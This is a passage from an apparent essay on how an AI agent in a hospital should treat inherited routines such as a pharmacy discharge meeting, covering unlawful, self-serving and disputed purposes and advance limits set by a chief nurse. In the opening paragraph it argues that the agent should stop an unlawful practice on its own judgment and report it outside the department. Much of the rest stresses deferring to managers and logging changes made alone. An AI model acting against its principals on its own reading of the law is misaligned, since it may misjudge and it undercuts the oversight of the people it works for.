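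Knowing what a routine is for also doesn't show that anyone should keep serving that purpose. If the purpose is unlawful, as at St George's, the hospital's managers have no authority to approve it. The agent should stop following the practice in its own work and tell whoever handles legal compliance. It also needs a way to report the practice outside the department, since the people in charge may be responsible for it. It shouldn't quietly correct the practice, because it could be mistaken about the law, and people already harmed may need the records to prove the harm.

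A self-serving purpose is harder to judge, because staff can reasonably want some things for themselves. If the nurse and the pharmacist value the meeting as their only chance to sit down in a twelve-hour shift, ending it might lead to resignations that hurt the hospital more than the saved time helps. If the pharmacy keeps the meeting to justify an extra post, the hospital has less reason to continue it. The manager responsible for both the budget and working conditions should decide, after hearing from the people who benefit. The agent should apply the same scrutiny to its own instruction, which may come from someone whose bonus depends on discharge times.

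When departments disagree about a purpose, someone with authority over all of them should decide. For the discharge meeting, that might be the chief executive or a committee that includes patients, who have the most to lose and no department to speak for them. The agent can help by setting out what each side would gain and lose under each option, including options nobody has proposed yet. Until a decision is made, the agent should normally leave the meeting as it is but ask for a decision date, because an indefinite delay favors whoever prefers the current arrangement.

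Some reasons for keeping a routine don't depend on its results. Bostrom and Ord limit their test to consequences and leave open whether other duties should constrain a decision. The hospital may owe patients a proper explanation of their medicines even if explaining them prevents no errors, and a trial of the meeting couldn't establish whether the hospital has that duty.

An agent that asked permission for everything would be nearly useless, so the chief nurse could decide in advance which changes it may make alone. She might let it move a meeting from two o'clock to half past one if both people are free, but require approval before it shortens one. She should probably also ask for a monthly list of the changes it made alone, since a series of small changes could end the meeting without anyone deciding to end it.
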